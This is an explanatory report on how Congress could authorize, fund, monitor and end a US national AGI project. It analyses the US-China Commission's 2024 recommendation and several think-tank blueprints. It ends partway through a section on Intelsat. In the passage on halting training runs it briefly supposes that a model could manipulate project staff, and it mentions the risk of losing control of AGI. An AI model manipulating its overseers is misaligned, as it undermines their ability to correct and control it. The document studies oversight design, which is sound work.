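# Congressional reporting, funding and sunset provisions in proposals for a US national AGI project

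## How can Congress start, fund, watch and stop a government program?

A national AGI project is a program that a national government owns, directs or mainly funds to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as people at all cognitive tasks. It is usually compared to the Manhattan Project, through which the United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Since 2024, several writers and one official body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, have proposed or predicted an American AGI project. The first recommendation in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress establish and fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

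Supporters first point to competition with China. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission, told Axios (2025) that the United States had to move first and that Americans should assume China's progress will surprise them. A related worry is theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, has the model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND Corporation finding that without government help it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing weights. The AI Frontiers commentary *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the security needed as unprecedented. Government ownership alone would not make a project secure. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project that relied on today's supply chain could bring Chinese sabotage into its own data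 centers.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness (2024), that only the government could provide a sane chain of command for a technology this powerful. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) is wary of nuclear analogies but finds it useful to compare the head of an AI company to a president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because in both cases one person's decision could harm millions.

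A national project would change who makes that decision, but would not necessarily involve more people in it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively guesses that centralizing would be bad because it would concentrate power. Forethought also suggests that a single project could provoke larger and earlier attacks. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that political decisions would displace competition, and applies this objection to government shareholdings in AI companies as well as outright ownership. If concentrated power is the main danger, much depends on whether anyone outside the project can monitor and stop it, which in the American system is largely the job of Congress.

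Some federal AI efforts fall outside the definition. The executive order behind the Genesis Mission of November 2025 compares its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but the Alexander Hamilton Society describes the mission as a scientific platform for government laboratories. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, whose four leaders he named in early October 2026, has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). A president can assemble such a group without a vote in Congress, but a program that spends billions of dollars needs one.

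### Authorization and appropriation

Congress normally makes two decisions about a program, in two separate laws. An authorization creates or continues the program and sets its terms. An appropriation lets an agency commit and spend money for a stated purpose, usually within a stated period. James Saturno of the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members and committees, explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (2023) that the Constitution requires only the appropriation. The expectation that an authorization comes first is based on each chamber's own rules, which the House adopted in 1837 and the Senate in 1850. The House acted after members complained that fights over policy were delaying appropriations bills.

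An executive order does not count as authorization under the House's rule unless its authority derives from a statute. The House can waive the rule, though, and the Senate's version is looser. If Congress funds a program that no law has authorized, the agency may still spend the money.

Suppose Congress wants a Frontier Computing Program in the Department of Energy to build AGI. The committees that handle energy and science write an authorization bill that gives the program a director, defines its purpose, requires a yearly report and authorizes $10 billion for the coming fiscal year, which runs from October 1 to September 30. Once both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it, the program exists but does not yet have any money.

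Funding starts with the president's budget request, due on the first Monday in February. Suppose the president asks for $8 billion. The department sends the appropriations committees a justification of the figure, and each chamber's energy and water subcommittee questions officials at a hearing. Each chamber has 12 appropriations subcommittees, and each subcommittee drafts a yearly spending bill, usually beginning in the spring (Saturno and Lynch, 2023, *The Appropriations Process*). Members settle on $6 billion. The $10 billion in the authorization was a ceiling, and Congress could have provided nothing. The bill then goes to the full committees, the two chambers and the president. If it is late, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, which provides temporary funding.

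In November the director signs a $4 billion contract with a cloud company. The signing creates an obligation, which is a legal commitment to pay. The payments, which budget officials call outlays, follow as the company delivers and may stretch over years. Members of Congress have less control if they object after the signing, because the government is already committed to pay, even if no money has gone out. The law confines the director to the amount, purpose and period set in the appropriation and, with limited exceptions, bars the director from withholding the money.

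The authorizing committees receive the first yearly report the following winter. In February, the department's next budget justification shows how the program used its money. Finally, the department's inspector general, an official inside the agency who reports to both its head and Congress, examines the cloud contract. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, may also examine it. The process takes about two years from the first bill to the first audit.

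Congress could also exempt the program from this yearly cycle by writing the power to spend into its authorizing law. Well over half of federal spending is set up this way, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*. Most of the large benefit programs are funded like this. An AGI project with the same arrangement would have steadier money, and Congress would have to pass a new law to take it away.

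### Four kinds of control

The tools in this cycle fall into four groups: information, money, time and inspection. Each does something that the others cannot.

Reports give members of Congress information. They can prompt a hearing, an awkward question or a new bill, and an official who knows that a report is due may behave differently in the meantime. But a duty to report does not oblige an official to do anything else. Suppose the Frontier Computing Program must tell Congress when a model in training shows that it can break into protected computer networks unaided. The committee chair receives such a report and asks the director to pause the training run. The director can refuse, because the run is lawful and already funded.

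If the appropriation for the same year had also barred the use of any funds to train a model beyond that point until Congress voted again, the director would have to stop. Moving money from another account would not help, because an agency needs legal authority for such a transfer. Saturno notes that Congress can block an activity by explicitly denying funds for it, even if another statute requires the activity. Congress would still need the report to know that the training had reached that point.

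Committees also give instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. Agencies tend to follow them, but as Saturno and Lynch explain, they do not bind an agency unless the bill makes them part of the law. A committee report's request to pause a program therefore carries less force than the same words in the bill.

Another advantage of the power over money is that Congress can use it by doing nothing. A program funded yearly cannot make new commitments unless Congress passes a new appropriation or a continuing resolution. But a smaller budget might slow the safety team as easily as the training run, unless the bill funds them separately. Congress can also use this power only as often as funding comes up for a vote, so the length of an appropriation or a contract affects control as well as efficiency.

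A sunset clause ends a program, power or body on a set date unless a new law renews it, while a termination vote ends a program that would otherwise continue. They differ in which side must pass a law. To terminate the imaginary program, its opponents need a majority in both chambers and then either the president's signature or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. A president who wanted to keep the program could therefore do so with the support of just over one-third of one chamber. Under a sunset clause, supporters need the majorities to renew the program, and it ends if Congress deadlocks.

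Congress came to rely on expiry dates after the Second World War. The director of the Bureau of the Budget testified in 1965 that an estimated 95 percent of programs, apart from one-time projects, had long-term or indefinite authorization at the war's end, and that twenty years later almost a third of the budget depended on yearly renewal. But Congress can let a program's funding authorization expire and still appropriate money for it. Saturno reports that the appropriation is then a sufficient legal basis for the program to continue, unless there is a sign that Congress meant to end it. The Energy Department's founding statute required yearly authorization of its appropriations, but a later Congress may ignore such a requirement because it is an instruction from Congress to itself.

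Congress needs inspections because its other controls depend on what the program chooses to disclose. A director who writes the yearly report can influence what it leaves out, but an inspector general or a GAO team can ask for the contract, the test results and the invoices. GAO's mandate covers "all matters related to the receipt, disbursement, and use of public money", which on its face would include an AGI project. GAO's findings carry weight, but it cannot order the program to act on them. It belongs to the legislative branch, and neither the executive branch nor the courts treat its legal opinions as binding. An inspector general can likewise only recommend that the director stop a training run.

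### What classification changes

Everything so far assumes that members can read the reports and discuss them. But a national AGI project would probably be largely secret, since fear of theft is one of the reasons for having it. Classification doesn't change Congress's legal power over money, but it reduces the number of people who know enough to use that power.

Knowledge of a classified program tends to stay with the committees responsible for it: Armed Services for a military program, the intelligence committees for an intelligence program, and the appropriations subcommittees that fund each. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), which Representative Harrigan of North Carolina offered to the annual defense bill in June 2026, would have the Pentagon assess the value of a centralized, highly secure AGI project of its own. It would not authorize the project itself.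 The Pentagon's main reports would follow the usual pattern, going to the House and Senate Armed Services committees, with the most sensitive material on China in a classified annex. The committees on science, commerce or the judiciary would not receive them automatically. Knowledge of the most tightly held programs can be limited to a handful of members.

The budget line is even harder to discuss. Agencies must ordinarily post their budget justifications online, so a reporter or a rival company can check the Frontier Computing Program's $8 billion request. If the program is classified, its amount and purpose may appear only in a classified annex, while the public bill shows a larger total that includes it. This makes it hard for a member to propose a cut. Under the rules the House has used for spending bills in recent years, the Rules Committee prints the text of each permitted amendment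 in its report, so an amendment that named the program and the sum would disclose both. If the amendment left them out, several hundred members would have to vote on something that most of them could not identify. Either chamber can hold a secret debate, but seldom does, and voters would learn little from it.

### Reading the proposals

The proposals for a national AGI project range from bill text to essays, and few were intended as statutes. They can all be compared by whether they provide for each kind of control, mention it without detail, or leave it out.

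A proposal provides for a control if it specifies who must do what, and when. Harrigan's amendment does this for reports to Congress: the defense secretary must send the first within 180 days of enactment, the next within another 180 days and one a year after that, to named committees and on listed subjects. Aschenbrenner only mentions the control over money. He predicts that Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, but he doesn't describe the terms. Hastings-Woodhouse provides in detail for reports on dangerous capabilities, due at regular intervals and whenever computing power grows by a set amount. These reports go to the project's board, selected executive branch officials and two internal teams, but not to Congress, so her proposal counts as omitting reports to Congress.

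A proposal that leaves out a form of congressional oversight doesn't necessarily reject it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants internal audits that go beyond standard government oversight, which suggests that she takes the standard kind for granted. Other authors may have left Congress to others, or written for readers inside the executive branch. Existing law also fills some of the gaps. A project would need appropriations even if the proposal didn't mention them, and GAO's mandate would cover its public money either way. But no general rule would require the project to tell Congress that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, or give the project an end date, so those provisions would have to be written in explicitly.

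## What did the US-China Commission recommend in 2024?

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000, through an annual defense act, to study how trade with China affects national security. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who later proposed the AGI program, explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress agreed around that time to make normal trade relations with China permanent, but wanted a body to monitor both China and the executive branch. The commission is part of the legislative branch, like GAO, and can only advise.

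The commission held six public hearings and heard 59 witnesses for its 2024 report. All 12 members voted to approve the report, which went to Congress on November 19, 2024 with 32 recommendations. They voted on the report as a whole, so the vote doesn't show how strongly each member felt about AGI. They also agreed on the ten most important recommendations. The AGI program comes first in the full list because that list follows the order of the chapters. It also comes first in the list of ten, which doesn't follow that order, so the commissioners probably put it there deliberately. Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that he had brought the idea for the program to his colleagues.

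### The wording, clause by clause

The commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund" a program for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which would require both an authorization and an appropriation. It did not suggest an amount of funding. It also did not name an agency to run the program, which leaves open which committees would oversee it.

The stated purpose would hardly limit spending if Congress copied it into an appropriation, because chips, power stations and salaries could all count as part of a race to AGI. If a committee asked the program's director to pause a dangerous training run, the director could answer that Congress had told the program to race. The recommendation contains no competing instruction about safety or security. The word "acquiring" also leaves open whether the government would own the finished system or have the use of one that a company owned.

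The recommendation then defines AGI as matching people, which is the usual standard, and also surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equaled the best human mathematicians would meet the first standard but not the second. Since the program has no end date, only acquiring AGI could finish it, and officials could disagree about whether that had happened. The definition's wording has also changed; MeriTalk, a news site, quoted a version in which AGI would "usurp" the sharpest minds.

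The commission then lists two specific actions. In the first, Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", meaning permission to sign contracts for several years of work. Such contracts make planning easier for companies but weaken Congress's yearly control over the money. They would go to leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". A statute would have to specify which officials could sign, for how many years and up to what amount, because the commission leaves these details open.

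Kuiken confirmed to Axios that this was more or less deliberate. The project would need "contract vehicles with AI companies", he said, and "we sort of left that to the executive branch." He described the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program as contracts with industry too, so he seems to have had in mind companies building AGI with government money rather than a government takeover. Such a program would still be a national AGI project if most of the money were public, but the government's control over it would depend heavily on the terms of the contracts.

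In the same clause, the commission asks for "associated funding" at a pace and scale that fit the goal of American leadership in AGI. Because leadership is relative, there is no total at which Congress could say that the program had enough. If China doubled its spending, the program's managers could argue that they needed to double theirs. However, the commission does not ask Congress to exempt the program from yearly appropriations, so members could still refuse an increase.

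The second action is a priority rating for AI supplies. The commission introduces both actions as "among" those it recommends, so Congress could add others without departing from the recommendation. But both listed actions give the executive branch more power, and the commission attaches none of the usual controls. It does not call for reports to Congress, an inspector, an end date for the program, or a scheduled congressional vote on whether to terminate it.

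The longer chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), repeats the recommendation without adding terms to it. Its key findings do not mention AGI. They put the United States ahead in AI models and total computing power, and describe China's success in AI as mixed. The chapter also reviews China's own national programs, including Project 596, which produced its atomic bomb in 1964. It concludes that sustained state support has given China clear advantages in some industries, along with the inefficiencies of central planning. This evidence is relevant to whether an American program would work, but it is not used in the recommendation.

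### What a DX rating would do

The commission recommended that Congress direct the defense secretary to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules that lets the federal government put its orders ahead of those from a supplier's other customers. A DX order also goes ahead of most defense orders.

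Suppose the imaginary Frontier Computing Program orders 50,000 chips from a company that has promised its next 80,000 to cloud providers. With a DX rating, the program gets the first 50,000. The cloud providers share the other 30,000 and wait for the rest. The program still has to pay for its chips. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, notes in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that the rating does not let the government seize private assets. Congress would therefore keep control over the program's purchases. But the delay would harm the cloud providers, and no appropriation would show that harm, so a member of Congress who read only the program's budget would miss it.

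Ball thinks the rating could cover, among other things, every graphics processor that Nvidia sells, existing processors in American data centers, AI models themselves, the services that supply training data, and industrial transformers. He compares the result to command and control over any resource that the government considers necessary for the race. How far the government's control extended would depend on what the program ordered and what the secretary rated, but the commission's wording does little to limit either because it never defines the AI ecosystem. Congress could narrow the provision by limiting the rating to particular items, or by requiring the secretary to report which customers' orders had been displaced by rated ones.

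The legal basis for these ratings is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950. The power to set priorities expires unless Congress renews it, so the AGI program's priority rating would depend on a sunset clause that Congress wrote for other reasons. If the act lapsed, the program would keep its contracts and money but could no longer get priority for new orders.

Letting the act expire would be a clumsy way to check an AGI project. Weapons programs rely on the same priority system, so members of Congress who wanted to restrain one AI program would have to disrupt much of the defense industry. Members would more likely renew the act for the sake of the weapons programs, and the AGI program's priority would continue without a separate debate.

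### What the same report asks for elsewhere

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission often includes deadlines and reporting requirements in its recommendations, so a general habit of omitting them does not explain their absence from its AGI recommendation. The table compares the order it proposed for the defense secretary on AGI with some of the duties it asked Congress to impose elsewhere in the 2024 report.

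| No. | Who would act | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defense secretary | Give AI items a DX rating | None |
| 10 | Trade Representative | Report on the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada | 90 days |
| 12 | GAO | Investigate safety certificates for consumer products and medical devices from China | None |
| 16 | Commerce Department's export control bureau | Give committees the details of licenses for exports to companies on a restricted list | 30 days after granting each license |
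| 25 | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Assess, in a classified study, whether agencies could detect China's preparations for conflict, and brief Congress | 180 days |
| 26 | Defense Department | Write a classified report on China's military communications, surveillance and electronic warfare | 60 days, then up to 60 more to deliver it and brief committees |

Most of these are single studies of China, which are much easier to specify than oversight of a new program. A 90-day trade report is a poor model for overseeing a laboratory for many years. The export license duty is a better model because it continues for as long as the bureau grants such licenses, and each use of the power requires a new disclosure to Congress, subject to limits on sharing the information further. Congress could design reporting for an AGI program the same way, by requiring a notice within 30 days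 whenever an official signed a multiyear contract or assigned a DX rating.

The commission wants Congress briefed on the intelligence assessment and the defense report even though both would be classified, so secrecy doesn't explain the difference either.

Some of the commission's recommendations also specify who would be in charge and how money could be spent. Congress would create a task force on China's access to technology, with its own budget and staff and the national security advisor in charge. A proposed fund to aid countries that recognize Taiwan could give no more than 15 percent of each year's money to any one country. A country that broke off relations with Taiwan would lose its eligibility immediately.

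The commission also recommends that Congress repeal China's permanent normal trade status, arguing that annual reviews could then return and would give the United States more leverage over China. This resembles the usual argument for a sunset clause, that a party has more reason to behave well if it needs renewal. The commission does not apply this reasoning to the companies that would build AGI or to the officials who would pay them.

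Recommendation 22 calls for legislation to set goals for economic relations with China. One goal is to make the executive branch more accountable to Congress and its actions more transparent. The commission cites the part of the Constitution that lists Congress's powers but proposes no mechanism for meeting this goal. Even so, the goal fits poorly with a grant of broad contracting authority that requires no report.

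The commission treats other large investments much as it treats AGI. It recommends significant federal spending on biotechnology and support for quantum technology at every stage of development, but gives no amount or end date for either. For quantum technology, it does ask the White House science office for a supply chain plan. Throughout the report, the commission specifies exactly what information it wants about China but leaves its proposals for government investment vague. The missing terms in the AGI recommendation may reflect this habit more than a decision to limit Congress's role.

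### Is the recommendation too thin?

Within days of the report, Ball objected that the government would be committing to spend whatever the race required, conceivably hundreds of billions of dollars over a few years. He also found almost no explanation for the recommendation. He wrote that the recommendation itself was the most detailed account of the policy in a report of nearly 800 pages, and that as far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else. The journalist Garrison Lovely similarly called the evidence threadbare in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*.

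Ball suspected that some of the authors had inserted the passage to test the public's reaction. Kuiken's account partly supports this. The idea did come from one commissioner, but he told Axios that he wanted to get the project "off the ground and running", which suggests he wanted more than a reaction.

Ball asks who would lead the project, whether the top companies would have to merge, and who would choose between their technical approaches. He also asks whether their foreign employees could take part, and whether the military would release AGI to the public or keep it for the government and its partners. He questions whether the Manhattan Project is the right model, suggesting that AGI may be more like electricity or the computer than a bomb, because its military value would come from the many things people built with it. If he is right, the program would also be harder to finish. The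 Manhattan Project had a clear goal, a working bomb, but a general-purpose technology can always be improved, so the program's managers would always have a reason to continue and Congress would have to set an end date.

The best reply to Ball is that he expects a bill, but the commission doesn't write bills. Its mandate is to recommend legislative and administrative action to Congress. Committees would then hold hearings, choose an agency, set the funding and add any reporting requirements they wanted. A short recommendation leaves them free to do so. If the commission had worked out every term, it might have lost its unanimous vote over details that Congress would have rewritten anyway.

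This reply explains the missing agency and sum well, since committees ordinarily settle such matters, but it explains the missing reasons less well. Congress has its own staff to draft statutes and created the commission for expertise on China. A member deciding whether to spend hundreds of billions of dollars would want to know why the commission thought a race was necessary and winnable. The reply also fits badly with Kuiken's statement to Axios that the commission had left the contract vehicles to the executive branch, not to Congress. If members enacted the recommendation roughly as written, agency officials would fill in many of the terms.

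Axios also asked about the risk of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken answered that he would rather the American government have the capability than the Chinese government, and that the country would have to confront risks "along the way". Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, said he didn't think the administration was completely opposed to regulation as events unfolded. Both expected to deal with safety later. That is reasonable if Congress can still change the program, but multiyear contracts make changes more expensive, and members might not know when to act if the program has no duty to report dangerous results.

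### The commission's later reports

Lawmakers and officials often do not act on the commission's advice, according to *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In early 2025 the commissioners were still taking their report to members of Congress and the administration, while Congress was busy with a large budget bill.

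The commission's next report, in November 2025, contained 28 recommendations. The first in the *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) is that Congress consider merging export control and sanctions offices from the departments of Commerce, Treasury, State and Defense into a single agency for economic pressure on foreign rivals. The commission listed the offices to be merged, but it never gave that much organizational detail for the AGI program.

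The commission's definition of AGI stayed in use after the program became less prominent. A commission working group used it again in March 2026 in *Two Loops*, a paper on China's open AI models. The paper is mainly about a different kind of competition, in which China can put cheap open models into its factories, collect data from them and use the data to improve its industry. The working group warns that limits on China's computing power for training may not prevent this. If so, the United States could reach AGI first and still face a serious Chinese advantage in manufacturing, which weakens the case for treating the rivalry as a single race.

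Schriver was chair and Kuiken was vice chair by the time the commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on November 18, 2026. The report has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to models, and the commission made 30 recommendations. The AI proposals that Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes are about Chinese models and chip exports. None of them is for an AGI program, but the article does not list all 30 recommendations, so the report may still include one.

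One of the 2026 proposals has a similar aim to the DX rating. It would require companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needed. This would protect American supply by restricting exports, without giving a government project first claim on the chips.

Another proposal would require independent security assessments before anyone used Chinese open-weight models, whose weights are free to download, for certain sensitive purposes, including critical infrastructure and national security work. Any permission would be temporary. The commission's proposal for an American AGI program two years earlier had included neither outside inspection nor an expiry date.

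## Which think-tank blueprints provide for reports, inspectors or an end date?

The commission left most of the terms of its AGI program to others, and several people have since proposed some. In April 2025, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project*, which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed her seven safety features that September. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for a project shared by the United States and its allies. The American government would own 52 percent of the project, so Congress would face many of the same questions as with a purely national one.

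In their passages on who would fund and control the project, none of the three blueprints sets an end date, schedules a vote on stopping it or requires its leaders to report to Congress. They instead assign oversight to a board of experts, a chain of command or allied governments. The table classifies those passages and the commission's recommendation using the test from the first section (provided for, mentioned or omitted).

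| Proposal | Date | Authorization by Congress | Funding | Reports to Congress | Inspector general or GAO access | Sunset | Termination vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | November 2024 | Mentioned | Mentioned: multiyear contracts, no amount | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| *America's Superintelligence Project* | April 2025 | Omitted | Mentioned: federal money with no expiry date, plus private investment | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
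| Hastings-Woodhouse | September 2025 | Provided for the board, omitted for the project | Omitted | Omitted, beyond what existing law requires | Mentioned: existing offices and an optional special inspector general | Omitted | Omitted |
| Forethought | January 2026 | Omitted | Mentioned: governments and companies buy shares | Omitted | Omitted | Mentioned: a deadline for new terms, but no expiry | Omitted |

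Aschenbrenner's essay is not in the table because what it says about Congress is a forecast, not a proposal.

### Hastings-Woodhouse's board

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralized government AGI project safer if one happens, and takes no position on whether it should. Citing Convergence Analysis's *Soft Nationalization* (2024), she notes that the government could control AI development to various degrees. She focuses on the extreme case, a single project under direct government control.

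The project might begin without a vote in Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a president could perhaps centralize development under the Defense Production Act, by making companies accept government contracts and taking over the supply of computing power. She adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

The board, however, would get its powers from an act of Congress. It could approve or block the training of a large model at a new level of computing power. It could also approve or block the use of a finished model for certain kinds of research inside the project. Its members would be civilians with specific knowledge of catastrophic AI risks. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against choosing them for their general standing in machine learning, because informal polling at a leading conference found that many researchers didn't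 know the term "artificial general intelligence".

Hastings-Woodhouse bases appointments to the AGI board on those of two nuclear bodies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules for civilian reactors, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the Energy Department's weapons sites. The president nominates the members of both, and the Senate confirms them. The safety board has up to five members, with no more than three from one party. The Energy Department must respond to the safety board's recommendations but can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AGI board's decisions to bind the project.

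If the imaginary Frontier Computing Program adopted this design, its technical team would have to write a safety case before training a new model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model would be safe in a particular setting. The board would then have to approve it by a supermajority before training began. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't set the size of that majority. At two-thirds, a board of five would need four votes, so any two members could block the training run.

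The team would return to the board after pre-training, the first main stage of training, and again before anyone in the project used the model. It would also need approval each time it wanted to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power. If the team couldn't show that the model was safe, even if only because nobody yet knew how to, the project would have to stop there. Hastings-Woodhouse expects this to happen and accepts that her rules would delay AGI until the science of testing and controlling models improved.

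Between these checkpoints, she would have the project's leaders receive regular reports, quarterly in her example, and another whenever a model showed a capability on a preset list. Her trigger for growth in computing power is based on "effective compute", which also counts better algorithms. The company policies she cites set that trigger at a doubling for OpenAI, a fourfold increase for Anthropic and a sixfold increase for Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew 64-fold, a project would have to submit six reports under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

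These additional triggers matter because AI may speed up AI research. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a case in which automated researchers make development 30 times faster. A quarterly report would then cover seven and a half years of progress at the old pace, and a yearly report to Congress would cover 30. She wants a hard limit on this acceleration so people can keep up.

For sudden discoveries, she proposes an emergency channel like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department now holds exercises that aim for delivery in under ten minutes. The National Security Agency could send a warning about an AI model to the president and the project's teams at the same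 time.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes only one regular way for Congress to get information about the project, through existing law on inspectors general. If the project were a Defense Department contract, that department's inspector general could investigate it, and the defense secretary would have to send Congress the inspector's findings twice a year. A version without sensitive material would become public within 60 days. The president might therefore learn of a dangerous capability in minutes, while Congress could wait half a year for a report that would cover it only if the inspector had looked into it. Congress could shorten the wait by adding the leaders of a few committees to the emergency list when it passed the act empowering the board.

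Hastings-Woodhouse also expects GAO to have some role, as it did in 2021 when it examined Operation Warp Speed, the federal Covid-19 vaccine program. But she doubts that GAO or an ordinary inspector general has the technical skill to judge how well a project manages AI risks, so she wants a specialized audit team. One option she gives is a special inspector general like those for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the 2008 bank rescue. She suggests this for the sake of expertise, but a special inspector general would also normally report to Congress, whereas a team of project employees would have to do so only if the law required it.

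Another team, devoted solely to estimating risk, would assign rough probabilities at each checkpoint to the harms that could follow from going ahead, including a loss of control over the model. These estimates could help Congress decide on the next year's funding, but Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't provide for Congress to see them.

She does ask Congress to improve the law on whistleblowers. The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely it is and when it might arrive. She suggests also protecting people who reasonably believe that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. Without regular reports, members of Congress would depend more on whistleblowers.

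### Pausing a project and ending it

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, even a junior engineer could halt a training run. The engineer would contact a designated colleague, who would stay away from the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. Within about an hour, the engineer might have to justify the halt in writing to the audit and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the board and a senior executive branch official within several more hours. The board would then decide whether training resumed. The president could also order a halt.

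During a pause the project would keep its staff, data centers, money and legal powers, and the board could vote to resume without asking Congress. A sunset clause would require the project to ask Congress for renewal even if its safety record were perfect. Hastings-Woodhouse wants leaders to keep the option of giving up on building AGI quickly, but she gives nobody the power to close the project and proposes no terms for its funding. If the board rejected every safety case for three years, the project would still exist, and Congress would have to decide on its own initiative what to do.

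The board's power to block a training run might also be weaker than it looks. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't explain whether a president could dismiss members who voted against a run, or who would enforce a vote that the project's director ignored. Congress could strengthen the board by barring federal spending on any run the board had not approved.

### How much money would Congress have to approve?

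Cost estimates vary widely, partly because people have different ideas of what the money would buy. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that a national project could bring forward the growth in computing power for AI by two years, so Congress would in effect be deciding what a two-year gain was worth.

Aschenbrenner notes that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product at their peaks, which The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* equates to about $100 billion today. At that rate, Congress would take ten years to spend $1 trillion, and Aschenbrenner predicts trillions in *Situational Awareness*. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that no such sum had appeared by May 2026, though some of Aschenbrenner's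 deadlines run to 2027 or later.

The Harrises expect a national project to cost significantly more than $300 billion a year. Analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest that much in infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI, and a national project would also have to pay for security, control and governance. The $300 billion was equal to almost 20 percent of all federal discretionary spending. That figure is already out of date, since Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion between them in 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported that year.

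Forethought expects a single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if computing power keeps growing as it has. It admits that governments might find it politically difficult to invest that much in one project. Congress could fit $100 billion a year into its ordinary spending bills, though not easily. A project that cost several times as much would push its supporters to look for money elsewhere, as both the Harrises and Forethought do.

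### Private money in Gladstone AI's plan

*America's Superintelligence Project* proposes that private investors pay to make the models more capable and receive the profits if the project builds a model it can sell securely. The government would pay for security, research on controlling AI, and oversight, because investors have little reason to fund them. The Harrises recognize that major government funding would need Congress's agreement. They want it as "no-year" money, which stays available until spent, so that continuing resolutions don't freeze the budget. They also admit that Congress rarely grants such money because doing so reduces its power over the budget.

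Splitting the funding between private and public money would weaken Congress further. Suppose investors in the Frontier Computing Program paid for a training run that alarmed the chair of a Senate committee. Cutting the program's appropriation would take money from its guards, auditors and safety researchers while the run continued. To stop the run, Congress would have to forbid it by law or attach conditions to federal money that the program could not do without. The Harrises also suggest tax breaks for investors if the project needs more money. Congress would have to pass those too, but it would not normally reconsider them in the yearly spending bills.

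The Harrises think that if one department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Energy Department, because of its experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear materials. The congressional committees that handle energy would then have a strong claim to oversee the project, which would settle a question the commission left open. But most of the specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that the government could run the project well from day to day. The department would supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control and the chain of command, while AI companies did much of the technical work.

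On oversight, the Harrises worry most about the chain of command. They write that a political appointee running the project for a four-year term might gain more power than any leader in history. They want checks on the people in charge from the start. They also want the ability to halt development after a serious security breach, or if evidence showed that superintelligence would be too hard to control or that oversight was close to failing.

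The Harrises take as their model the chain of command for nuclear weapons, in which commanders can make some narrowly defined decisions quickly and must refer others upward. They leave much of the design open, asking how many people must approve a major decision, which decisions count as major, who checks that foreign agents have not compromised the people in the chain, and how the project's leaders stay accountable to elected representatives. They do not give Congress a task, though it is an obvious part of the answer to the last question.

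The Harrises are more specific about how overseers should get information. They want the people overseeing the project to talk to its researchers directly and constantly, because some AI companies use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. They report that dozens of people in government and the companies complained to them about this filtering. They also want whistleblower protections and a duty to report problems, but they don't say who would receive the reports. A congressional committee that heard only from the project's director would also get filtered information, so it would be useful for Congress to give its own staff the right to interview researchers.

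### Does the Intelsat model contain a sunset?

Forethought bases its treaty on Intelsat, the international organization that built and ran the first global communications satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Congress passed a law in 1962 that created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries on the system. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager.

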